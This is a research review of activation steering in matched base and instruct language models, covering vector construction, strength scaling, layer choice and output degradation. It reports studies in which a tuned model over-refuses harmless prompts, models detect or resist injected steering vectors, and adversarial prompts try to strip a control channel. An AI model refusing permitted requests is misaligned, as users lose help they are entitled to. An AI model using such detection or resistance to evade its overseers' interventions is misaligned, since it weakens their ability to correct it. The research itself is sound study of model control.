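| Prompt and answer | 25 | 43 |
| Answer without a prompt | 22 | 20 |

The best source for a steering vector was text that requested the behaviour but included no example of it in an answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector comes from just before the model produces the behaviour, not from text where the behaviour has already appeared. On tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, activations read just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over text that included the answer.

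Braun and colleagues also compared activations from before and after an answer but found that neither was clearly better. The two studies might disagree because of the difference between multiple choice and free text, or because Braun and colleagues used one layer and usually one strength, while Ye and colleagues searched for the best settings for each source.

In an instruct model, the obvious place to read such a state is at the template tokens just before the answer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position. A base model given a plain request may not be about to answer it. A method that reads the last token of the prompt could therefore produce a better vector for the instruct model, even if both models would respond equally well to a good one. This is a conjecture, because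 Ye and colleagues did not test base models.

They also found that the last token's activation contains a lot of information unrelated to the target behaviour, including the chat format and the question. To remove it, they ran the final question and the start of the answer again without the request for the behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activation. Compared with an ordinary difference in means, this raised the success rate from 35% to 55% in Llama, from 58% to 73% in Qwen and from 60% to 86% in Gemma. These gains are as large as many of the reported gaps between base and instruct models, and they come only from a better choice of activations for computing the steering vector.

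### Prompts that fail to bring out the trait

A base model prompted to be rude may continue with something neutral. If the experimenter counts that text as rude, the steering vector becomes less accurate.

Suppose the true difference between rude and polite activations has length 10, and random variation adds an error of length 3 at right angles to it. The vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true direction. If only 30% of the supposedly rude examples are rude and the rest resemble the polite ones, the true part shrinks to 3 while the error stays about the same, and the similarity falls to 0.71. Increasing α makes up for the lost length but also enlarges the error.

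Moskvoretskii and colleagues filter out such failures. In the Olmo-3 base model, 72% of the pairs from descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. The dialogue vector should therefore have more than twice the sampling error of the description vector, but it worked almost as well. A low pass rate therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a vector if the experimenter removes the failures.

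This is harder when the vector comes from the end of the prompt, as in Xu's analogy study, because the experimenter has to generate an answer separately before checking it. Another solution is to run both models on the same finished text, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking.

### Equal α with unequal activations

Using the same α in two models is an unfair test of even a good vector if the models' activations differ in length. Maczan gives typical lengths of about 2 for Llama, 12 for Qwen and 50 for Gemma. A vector of length 1 would be half as long as a typical activation in Llama, about 8% as long in Qwen and 2% as long in Gemma.

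The way the experimenter loads a model can matter too. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that storing Qwen's weights in 4 bits, to save memory, raised the length of its activations at layer 10 from about 50 to about 430. An α of 60 in the compressed model was then equivalent to an α of about 7 in the ordinary one. (The steering vector had length 1 in both.)

The usual remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

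h ← h + c · ‖h‖ · v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen fraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses the length of each token's own activation, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the average length, so every token gets the same addition. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also uses a fraction of the activation length, because that length grows with model size.

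Experimenters can also keep α and report the fraction next to it, as in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026):

relative strength = |α| · (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of an activation)

The large differences in length above are between model families or between ways of storing the weights. Lengths probably differ less between an instruct model and its base model, because the instruct model starts from the base model's weights. This assumption needs checking, since even a moderate difference could matter near the steering strength at which text breaks down.

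Equal fractions also don't guarantee equal effects. Suppose one model's activations are all close to (50, 1) or (50, −1). Their length is about 50, but almost all of it comes from the first coordinate, which is nearly the same for every token. A vector with c = 0.1 has length 5, more than twice the distance between the two kinds of activation. The same fraction would be a much smaller disturbance in a model whose activations have the same length but vary more.

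One way around this is to match the models on a result instead of a length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts the strength of each fixed-strength method until the average concept score, computed from the activations, reaches a chosen target. It measures damage to the model as perplexity on Wikipedia text, which suits both base and instruct models. The paper uses this procedure to compare steering methods, but it could also be used to compare the two models in a matched pair.

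### Layers chosen for one model

The best layer for steering can also differ between a base model and its instruct version. Suppose steering raises the base model's score by 20 points at layer 14 and 8 at layer 20, and raises the instruct model's score by 9 points at layer 14 and 22 at layer 20. An experimenter who chose layer 20 by testing the instruct model would report that the instruct model leads by 14 points. If they had chosen layer 14 by testing the base model, they would report that the base model leads by 11. With each model steered at its own best layer, the instruct model leads by only 2.

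The invented shift of six layers is not extreme. In Keeman's study of emotions, the layer where a classifier worked best shifted by 14 layers between the Llama-8B base and instruct models, although that layer may not be the best one for steering.

*A Geometric Account* steers every model three quarters of the way through its layers, which is layer 24 in both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This treats the two versions alike, but that depth could still suit one better than the other. For most of its models, *Steer Like the LLM* uses the layer that earlier work had searched for and found most effective.

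Searching separately for each model can favor the one with noisier scores, because the highest of 30 noisy scores is usually too high, and more noise inflates it further. Ye and colleagues warn that their best scores may overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. When they chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another, activations from just before the answer still gave better vectors than answers alone.

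## Why might a base model's output become messier under steering?

The broadest tests of steering damage cover only instruct models, so it isn't known how much messier the output of steered base models is. Some evidence suggests that strong steering harms base models more. In the tool-calling experiment, the Gemma-3-4B base model's success rate fell at high α, while the instruct model's did not. A noisy vector, such as one from contrast prompts that failed to bring out the trait, could make any model's output messier. The explanations below concern the model that receives the vector. Researchers have tested only one of them, that the direction is weakly connected to the output, by steering both models of a matched pair.

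### Many possible continuations

A base model might continue "How was your weekend?" as a dialogue, a list of conversation starters or a hotel advertisement. Adding a cheerfulness vector makes cheerful continuations more likely, including those that don't answer the question.

Adding a fixed amount to a continuation's log probability multiplies its weight by a fixed factor, and dividing that weight by the new total gives the continuation's new probability. In this invented example, the vector doubles the weight of an answer, leaves the weight of further questions unchanged and multiplies the weight of an advertisement by eight.

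| Continuation | Multiplier | Base, before and after | Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 2 | 60% → 52% | 98% → 96% |
| More questions | 1 | 30% → 13% | 1% → 0.5% |
| An advertisement | 8 | 10% → 35% | 1% → 4% |

The same steering increases off-task text by about 2 percentage points in the instruct model and 8 in the base model, which was already off task 40% of the time.

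If this explanation is right, a steered base model should often change genre or speaker while remaining fluent. Fixing the genre in advance, with worked examples or the first words of an answer, should make the output less messy. In the Assistant Axis experiments, adding the axis to base models changed what kind of person they described, which shows that steering can change the speaker. The experiments did not measure how often the models strayed from the task.

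### How much tuning narrows the output

Several recent studies measure how many continuations a model assigns substantial probability, though none involves steering. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025; not the Yang of SteerScope) uses the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. If a model always chose between four equally likely tokens, its branching factor would be 4. In matched pairs from the Llama families, the base model's branching factor was usually two to five times the tuned model's. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the text's genre and speaker are established and where tuning could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2.

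The difference extends to content. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had matched base and instruct models from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes. The base models' stories varied more, and the gap grew with model size because larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger instruct models wrote less varied ones. Asking the instruct models for several different stories at once didn't close the gap.

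Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo-3-7B on 15 tasks. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final tuned models. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the drop came from less variety among correct answers and the rest from fewer errors. On instructions with checkable constraints, 83% came from less variety among correct answers. In story writing, the effective number fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and a judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A judge comparing steered stories would therefore rate the base model's worse even if the steering vector had no effect.

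Karouzos and colleagues also studied models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. These models kept about 93% of the base model's variety. If a wide range of continuations makes output messier under steering, their output should be nearly as messy as the base model's and much messier than that of the versions that went through SFT.

The closest thing to a steering test in these studies is an experiment with random sampling. Yang and colleagues sampled less likely tokens more often while models reasoned through science and maths questions. The table shows accuracy under cautious and unrestricted sampling.

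| Model | Cautious | Unrestricted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-70B instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 12.5 |

The 70B pair is more informative because its two models started at almost the same accuracy. The base model had more unlikely tokens to choose from than the instruction-tuned model, and its accuracy fell more when it chose them. However, steering pushes every token in a consistent direction, so it may not do the same kind of damage as random choices.

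Prompt format accounts for an unknown part of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues gave the tuned models their chat templates, and *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that such templates reduce the variety of instruct models' output. A few words can also narrow a base model's output. When a small instruct model supplied single words at points where the Llama-3-70B base model's predictions were uncertain, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. This fits the prediction that supplying the start of an answer would make a steered base model's output less messy, but nobody seems to have tested this by steering a base model with and without those words.

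Strong steering may also make a model's outputs more alike. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of OLMo-2 towards toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false or unsupported answers. As the steering strength rose, the outputs became less coherent and less varied. A base model's spread over many genres could explain why moderate steering sends it off task, but it doesn't explain this loss of variety under strong steering.

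### A direction that barely reaches the output

A base model may also represent a trait along a direction that its later layers hardly use. Steering along that direction should barely change the output at a given α, but the output becomes messy when the experimenter raises α to get a visible effect.

Suppose each unit of α lowers coherence by 1 point in both models, but raises the trait score by 10 points in the instruct model and only 2 in the base model. Raising the trait score by 20 points then lowers coherence by 2 points in the instruct model and 10 in the base model. This explanation predicts that the base model loses much more coherence than the instruct model when both show the same amount of the trait, but that the losses are similar when both are steered with the same α.

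Billa's measurements in the Gemma-2-2B base model support the idea that effect and damage have different causes, so that a long vector in the wrong place does damage without achieving much. Billa steered towards 27 concepts and measured the damage as the KL divergence each vector caused in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This damage had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the length of the vector. The benefit relative to the damage correlated instead with how well the output step could already decode the concept, at 0.65. For simple arithmetic, steering at the recommended layer raised the target's probability by 0.84 per unit of KL, compared with 0.09 at the middle layer.

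*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that a probe can find a direction that predicts the correct answer but has no effect when used for steering. Xun studied six sizes of Pythia, all base models, at eight points in pretraining. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicted the correct answer to a set of controlled questions almost perfectly from the first checkpoint onwards. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the others. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was no different from that of random vectors. In four of the other five, steering made the correct answer less likely.

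In the 12-billion-parameter model, the activations' typical component along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, but steering along that direction still had almost no effect. Xun concludes that the model's activations contain the information long before its output depends on it.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary steering. First, Xun steered with probe directions rather than differences in means. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many of them. Billa's tests showed that steering can fail even at layers where a classifier succeeds. Second, the probes were nearly perfect even in a 160-million-parameter model that had barely begun training. They may have been detecting some surface feature of the prompt, and there would be little reason to expect the output to depend on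 such a feature. Some of the five exceptions may also be due to chance, which alone would produce about two in 48 tests at Xun's threshold.

In Nadaf's tests on short tasks, the answer was readable but not steerable in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model, all of them in Mistral models. In another 10, steering worked although the answer was not readable. Nadaf tested readability with the logit lens, which detects an answer only if it is already in a form the output step can use. Passing that test rules out much of the problem Xun describes, so these results need not contradict Xun's. Together, the results suggest that steering usually works along a direction the output step can read, but may well have no effect along one found by a probe.

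A model can also depend on a direction without responding as desired when steered along it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a model's activations on medical questions contained information about when it was going wrong, but adding a fixed vector did not correct it. Erasing that information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model did depend on it. One possible reason is superposition, in which a model stores several features along overlapping directions. Pushing along one feature's direction then disturbs the others, which would produce side effects without the intended benefit.

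Tuning can change the connection while leaving the direction in place, as Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, and the vectors in its MLP layers that promote toxic words hardly changed. Instead, the tuned model activated those vectors less, and the researchers could restore the toxicity by making them easier to activate. Tuning weakened a connection in this case, but it would have to strengthen one to explain why base models' output is messier under steering.

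Ward and colleagues found such a strengthening in their matched pair, where similar vectors triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but never in its base model. This experiment tested directly for a weak connection, but it measured only backtracking words, so it doesn't show that the base model's text became messier. The vector also needed at least moderate strength to work in the reasoning model. They suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, so even a tuned model may need fairly strong steering if only one of them is used.

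### Small errors over a long answer

A language model reads its own output as it writes, so one strange token can affect everything after it. If each token has a small, independent chance p of derailing the text for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens derails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical case where one model has a 1% chance of derailing at each token and another has a 0.2% chance, 87% of the first model's 200-token answers would derail, compared with 33% of the second's. For 5-token answers, the figures would be 5% and 1%, so a short test could miss a difference that is obvious in longer answers.

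The formula also shows that the effect of steering can be harder to see when a model's output is already messy. Suppose steering adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk per token in both models, raising it from 0.8% to 1.0% in the base model and from 0.05% to 0.25% in the instruct model.

| Model | Derailed without steering | Derailed with steering | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 87% | 7 |
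| Instruct | 10% | 39% | 30 |

Steering spoiled about a third of the previously clean answers in each model, which shows that it did the same damage per token. This isn't visible from the steered rates or the increases.

A model sometimes recovers after its text derails, so how much errors compound depends on the chance of recovery as well as the chance of an error. If normal text has a chance p of derailing at each token and derailed text has a 5% chance of returning to normal, the derailed share of a very long text settles at p/(p + 0.05). That share is 17% when p is 1% and 4% when p is 0.2%. In the Conrad experiment, the model could recover after a run of degenerate passages, but this was uncommon even without steering.

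Yang and colleagues' experiments with interrupted text suggest how models might react to an error. When they replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the model continued. The fall doesn't necessarily mean the text had recovered, because a model stuck in a loop also has a low branching factor. When they inserted an unexpected report into a plan the model was following, the branching factor rose most in the less heavily tuned models. If a strange token from steering has the same effect, a base model would have more ways to go wrong just after its first error.

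Nadaf's results fit the compounding-errors explanation. Answers were at most 10 tokens long, and at the best layer and strength, steering almost never lowered the average accuracy on a task, even in base models. But short answers also leave little room for a change of genre or a failure to stop, so the result doesn't favor compounding errors over those explanations. To decide between them, researchers would need to record the token at which each answer first goes wrong, for both models in a matched pair. A constant risk per token would produce errors throughout the answer, whereas a wrong choice of genre would usually show near the start.

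### Repeated words

Repetition is an error that makes further repetition more likely, and base models appear more prone to it. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested seven matched pairs of base and instruct models, plus one other instruct model, on sentences with a missing word. The same word correctly completed four different sentences, with one, three or seven other sentences in between.

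By the fourth sentence, the word's log probability had risen by 2.1 to 4.1 in the base models and by 0.6 to 1.9 in the instruct models. If these are natural logarithms, the word became about 8 to 60 times as likely in the base models and 2 to 6 times as likely in the instruct models. The effect was as strong after seven intervening sentences as after one in the base models, but it faded in the instruct models. On a related classification task, switching off the ten attention heads most closely tied to earlier occurrences reduced the effect from 6.9 to 2.6 in the Llama 3 base model but hardly changed it in the instruct model.

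This suggests how steering could start a loop. A vector raises the probability of a word, the model writes it a few times, and each occurrence makes the next more likely. The loop should then begin at a lower α in a base model. But Ren and Wang did not steer the models or generate long texts with them, and repeating a correct answer may involve a different mechanism from looping on a word. Tuning also doesn't fully prevent loops, since Xu's "imagine" loops occurred in instruct models.

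### Knowing when to stop

In a transcript, an answer is normally followed by another question, so a base model that has finished answering may write the user's next message, answer that too, and continue until it reaches the length limit. Instruct models learn during tuning to end their turn with a special token. An ordinary trait vector is unlikely to add this behavior, so a steered base model will usually lack it, as an unsteered one does. Cutting the text at the first new turn should remove this mess without changing the vector's effect.

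*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, tested how much of an assistant's behaviour can come from vectors. The experimenter froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained one or three vectors for each of its 36 layers. The training resembled SFT and used 100 to 20,000 conversations from the Tülu 3 dataset, but it adjusted at most 276,000 numbers, compared with the model's 4 billion parameters. A judge scored the results on 25 tasks, rating how well the model followed instructions, helped the user, stayed coherent and ended its turns.

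Nine of the eleven training runs produced usable vectors. With the best of them, the base model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and came close to the official instruct model's scores. Its main weakness was failing to end its turns, though it ended them far more often than without the vectors. With one of the better sets, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its trained strength, the model typically lasted six to eight exchanges before it began inventing the user's messages. Long conversations and repetitive requests, such as a series of sums, made the problem worse.

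Stopping is hard to control with a fixed vector because the vector applies the same push at every token, whereas ending a turn requires a sharp change at one moment. The vectors can make the end token more likely in general, but the base model still has to detect when the answer is complete. Changing the strength illustrates this difficulty. With the vectors reversed, the model still wrote conversations but rarely ended a turn. At three times the trained strength it tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it stopped immediately.

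The way the vectors were trained may also partly explain the poor stopping. Memory limits restricted each training example to 256 tokens, so many longer answers were probably cut off before their end token. The experimenter trained the vectors to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages, and suspects this used up some of their capacity. Vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at stopping than some trained on far fewer, which suggests the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

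The experiment compared the steered base model with its official instruct version on the same tasks, but did not steer the instruct version. It shows that trained vectors can make a base model behave much like an assistant by adding the habits it lacks, as Sinii and colleagues found for maths problems. The experiment did not test how much a trait vector would add to the run-on text that a base model already produces.

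## Can tuning also make a model harder to steer?

Some kinds of tuning make a model respond less to steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that DPO suppressed traits such as evil in Olmo-3-7B, and in Xu's experiments, Gemma instruct models collapsed at higher values of α. Other recent studies examine whether tuned models can detect a steering vector or recover from one partway through an answer.

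### Steerability after different kinds of tuning

Olmo-3's developers trained an Instruct model and a reasoning model called Think from the same 7-billion-parameter base. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applies a learned steering method for honesty to both branches. The table gives the method's steering score, a form of F1 where higher is better.

| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
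| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

DPO lowered the score in both branches, but the last stage raised it again in Think. The paper hypothesizes that safety training adds filters that block changes of persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible. All the scores are low, however. Heidari and colleagues also found that the final Think model was the most steerable, but in their test the effect of steering grew at DPO as well. A drop in the score after SFT doesn't show that the final model is harder to steer than its base.

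Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, kept the base model fixed and varied the training method. They used ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO, to train Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests. The base model refused 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the ORPO model refused 31.2%. Subtracting a refusal vector at α = 20 lowered this to 20.4%, so steering undid only about a third of the unwanted refusals. Some of the drop may be noise, because 7% of answers to another set of harmless prompts switched from refusing to complying when they ran the same model twice.

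*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that tuning also makes models harder to steer through their prompts, and that heavier training has a larger effect. This isn't evidence about steering vectors, since a model could ignore a request for another point of view and still respond strongly to a change in its activations.

### Returning to the task partway through an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a steered model sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the question. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a better explanation of probability. The steering vector was still active during this second attempt, which included a stray reference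 to Snell's law from optics.

The experimenters gave the models 38 requests for explanations while steering them with unrelated directions taken from sparse autoencoders. They set the strength for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three sizes of Gemma 2. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

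All five models are instruct models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning causes the resistance. McKenzie and colleagues also can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Even in the 70B model, fewer than 4% of steered answers showed a successful restart, although the judge would have missed cases where the model drifted back to the topic without announcing it.

Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart, so a restart doesn't require it to detect the vector. Given the off-topic opening of a steered answer, the unsteered 70B model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, against about 50% under steering. The vector therefore makes corrections rarer and less successful.

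The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues had the steered model continue from different openings and scored only the continuation for relevance. The average score was 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. Having on-topic text to continue therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, or the act of correcting may engage another mechanism in the model.

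Instructions can also make a model more resistant to steering. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. An instruct model might therefore resist more than its matched base model simply because it is better at following such an instruction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but didn't change the share of restarts that improved the answer.

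### Noticing an injected vector

The evidence that tuning matters is stronger for detection of added vectors. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as bread to Gemma-3-27B's activations. They told the model that someone might have injected a thought, asked whether it detected one, and compared how often it reported a thought with and without a vector.

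| Model | With a vector | Without a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B base | 40–42% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B instruct, α = 4 | 39% | 0% |

The base model claimed to detect a thought about as often as the instruct model, but the base model's answer didn't depend on whether there was a vector. The base model received plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, though this format doesn't fully explain the difference, because the instruct model still detected some vectors in plain text, with no false positives.

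In Olmo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared at DPO. After SFT, the model reported a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with a vector than without one, while after DPO it did so 9.8 points more often. Macar and colleagues then trained the SFT version themselves on 5,000 preference pairs. DPO produced a difference of +14.4 points, while training the model to imitate only the preferred answers gave −13.5. DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter more than the content of the good answers.

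Tuning also hides some of the model's ability to detect vectors. Removing the refusal direction from the Gemma instruct model raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at α = 2, and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn during tuning to deny having thoughts or internal states, which leads them to deny detecting vectors too.

### A general push towards "yes"

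A steering vector might make a model say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding the same vectors while asking two kinds of question. One asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and the other had an answer that was plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

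With the strongest vectors at the earliest layer, the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the control questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. In this model, the apparent detection was entirely a shift towards answering "yes".

Macar and colleagues' zero false-positive rate doesn't rule out this objection, because the trials without a vector had nothing pushing the model towards "yes". Their better evidence comes from pairs of concepts, A and B, for which they added the vector A − B in one trial and B − A in another. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of these opposite vectors could trigger it. Both vectors triggered detection in 23% of pairs made from concepts that the model usually detected, and in 3% of pairs made from other concepts.

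They also traced detection to features in later layers that promote "No" by default. Injected vectors switch these features off, and resetting them to their unsteered values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most prominent feature responded much less clearly in the base model. These results rule out the simplest form of the objection, but a vector that switches off a default "No" could also produce false answers to unrelated questions. Asking the Gemma model Hahami's control questions under the same vectors would test this more directly.

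Hahami and colleagues also devised a test in which a push towards "yes" would not improve the model's accuracy. They listed ten sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one of them, and asked the model which sentence contained the injected thought. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger vector, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the experimenters added the vectors at later layers. These tests could also be run on a base model, since the prompt ends just before the sentence number, but the experimenters used only the instruct model.

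*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that models can detect an injected vector but often guess wrongly which concept it represents. When the experimenters stopped steering before the answer, models identified the concept correctly much less often, which suggests that they often name it because the vector is making them talk about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but questions whether they represent their own state or merely react to something irregular.

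### Noticing without resisting

A model that detects steering may still be affected by it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven instruct models to report injected vectors. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and had no false positives. Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions. The table shows how often steering produced the intended wrong answer, averaged over six strengths.

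| Instruct model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Further tuning made every model easier to steer, even though it also taught models to detect the steering vector. This was partly because the fine-tuned models stayed fluent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent and so couldn't count as the intended wrong answer. The fine-tuned version stayed coherent and tended to give that answer.

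The fine-tuning also damaged the models in ways that could make them easier to mislead. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a broad knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems. We therefore can't attribute the increase in steering success to detection itself. Rivera and Africa suggest that the models use the signal to report a vector but not to counteract its effect on later tokens, and that resisting it would require separate training.

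### Matching the vector to the training data

A tuned model might also seem hard to steer because its steering vector was made from unsuitable examples. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model responds better to vectors made from its own fine-tuning data. The paper used Tülu-3-8B, whose training data is public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base model on undisclosed data.

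The experimenters pooled examples of refusing and complying from seven datasets, three of them from Tülu's training data. They ranked the examples by membership scores, which use a model's token probabilities to estimate whether it saw an example in training. They then made refusal vectors from different selections of these examples and added them to the models' activations while the models answered harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model newly refused at one or more tested strengths.

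| Examples used to make the vector | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| Random samples | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Most likely training examples, combined ranking | 100 | 91.8 |
| Least likely training examples, combined ranking | 100 | 93.2 |
| Most likely training examples, Min-K%++ score | 100 | 68.7 |
| Least likely training examples, Min-K%++ score | 100 | 93.1 |

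Almost every vector worked on almost every request in Tülu, so these results can't show whether matching helps. In Llama, selecting the examples scored as most likely to be training data made the vectors worse. None of the seven datasets is known to be in Llama's training data, so there were no known training examples to select. Bodin and colleagues suggest that the vectors got worse because the selection shifted the average activations and reduced the separation between refusals and compliant answers.

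Comparing the datasets individually also gives little support to the idea of a match. On a broader measure of refusal steering, the three datasets from Tülu's training data gave better vectors on average than the other four, but this was true in both models, and the advantage was slightly larger in Llama. Those three datasets may simply contain clearer examples.

Llama needed slightly stronger steering than Tülu. With vectors of length 1 made from the whole pool, the typical lowest strength that produced a refusal on the three sets of harmless requests was 3, 1 and 5 in Tülu, and 4, 2 and 6 in Llama. Two ways of tuning one base model can therefore produce somewhat different responses to steering, though part of the difference could come from the length of the models' activations. Bodin and colleagues did not steer the base model.

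### Building in control during pretraining

Pretraining can also make a model steerable. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to use a separate control channel from the start of pretraining. Their example is a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the preceding text, so a few informal sentences can make it write like Reddit. If the model receives the source as a separate input during training, it can learn to rely on that input instead.

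Mancelle's channel describes roughly the next 256 tokens of text using 844 features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder for another model, and each groups several related concepts. A separate encoder network processes them, and the part of the model that writes text can read the result but can't change it. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together in the training data, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the channel more useful. When the finished model writes, it predicts the features of its own next passage, and the experimenter steers it by blending in the features of the desired concept.

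Castillo and colleagues compared Mancelle with three other models on concepts from *AxBench*. The closest match was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on Mancelle's ordinary conversations. Mancelle expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did when Pythia was steered with difference-in-means vectors or probe directions, prompted, or fine-tuned separately for each concept. Difference-in-means vectors came close only at strengths that ruined the text. However, Pythia expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle after extra fine-tuning on conversations that stated the concept in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B reached about the same strength as Mancelle through prompting and wrote better answers overall, but they were trained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

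Mancelle's control was also harder to undo from the prompt, but not through activations. An automated search looked for text to append to the request that would remove the concept from the answer. Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 26% for prompted Qwen and 19% for prompted SmolLM3. Against a stronger attack, which optimised four artificial tokens directly, Mancelle still scored 1.06 out of 2, while the other models, controlled by ordinary steering, prompting or fine-tuning for single concepts, scored 0.60 or less. But vectors added to the residual stream weakened Mancelle's control about as much as they weakened steering in other models.

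Mancelle also went through SFT, partly on conversations that demonstrate steering. To separate the effect of its design from the effect of the training data, Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of almost the same size with the same data and recipe. After the prompt attacks, the version with the control channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 for the concept, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method. Since the tuning was the same, the advantage must come from the control channel and the way the model learned to use it.
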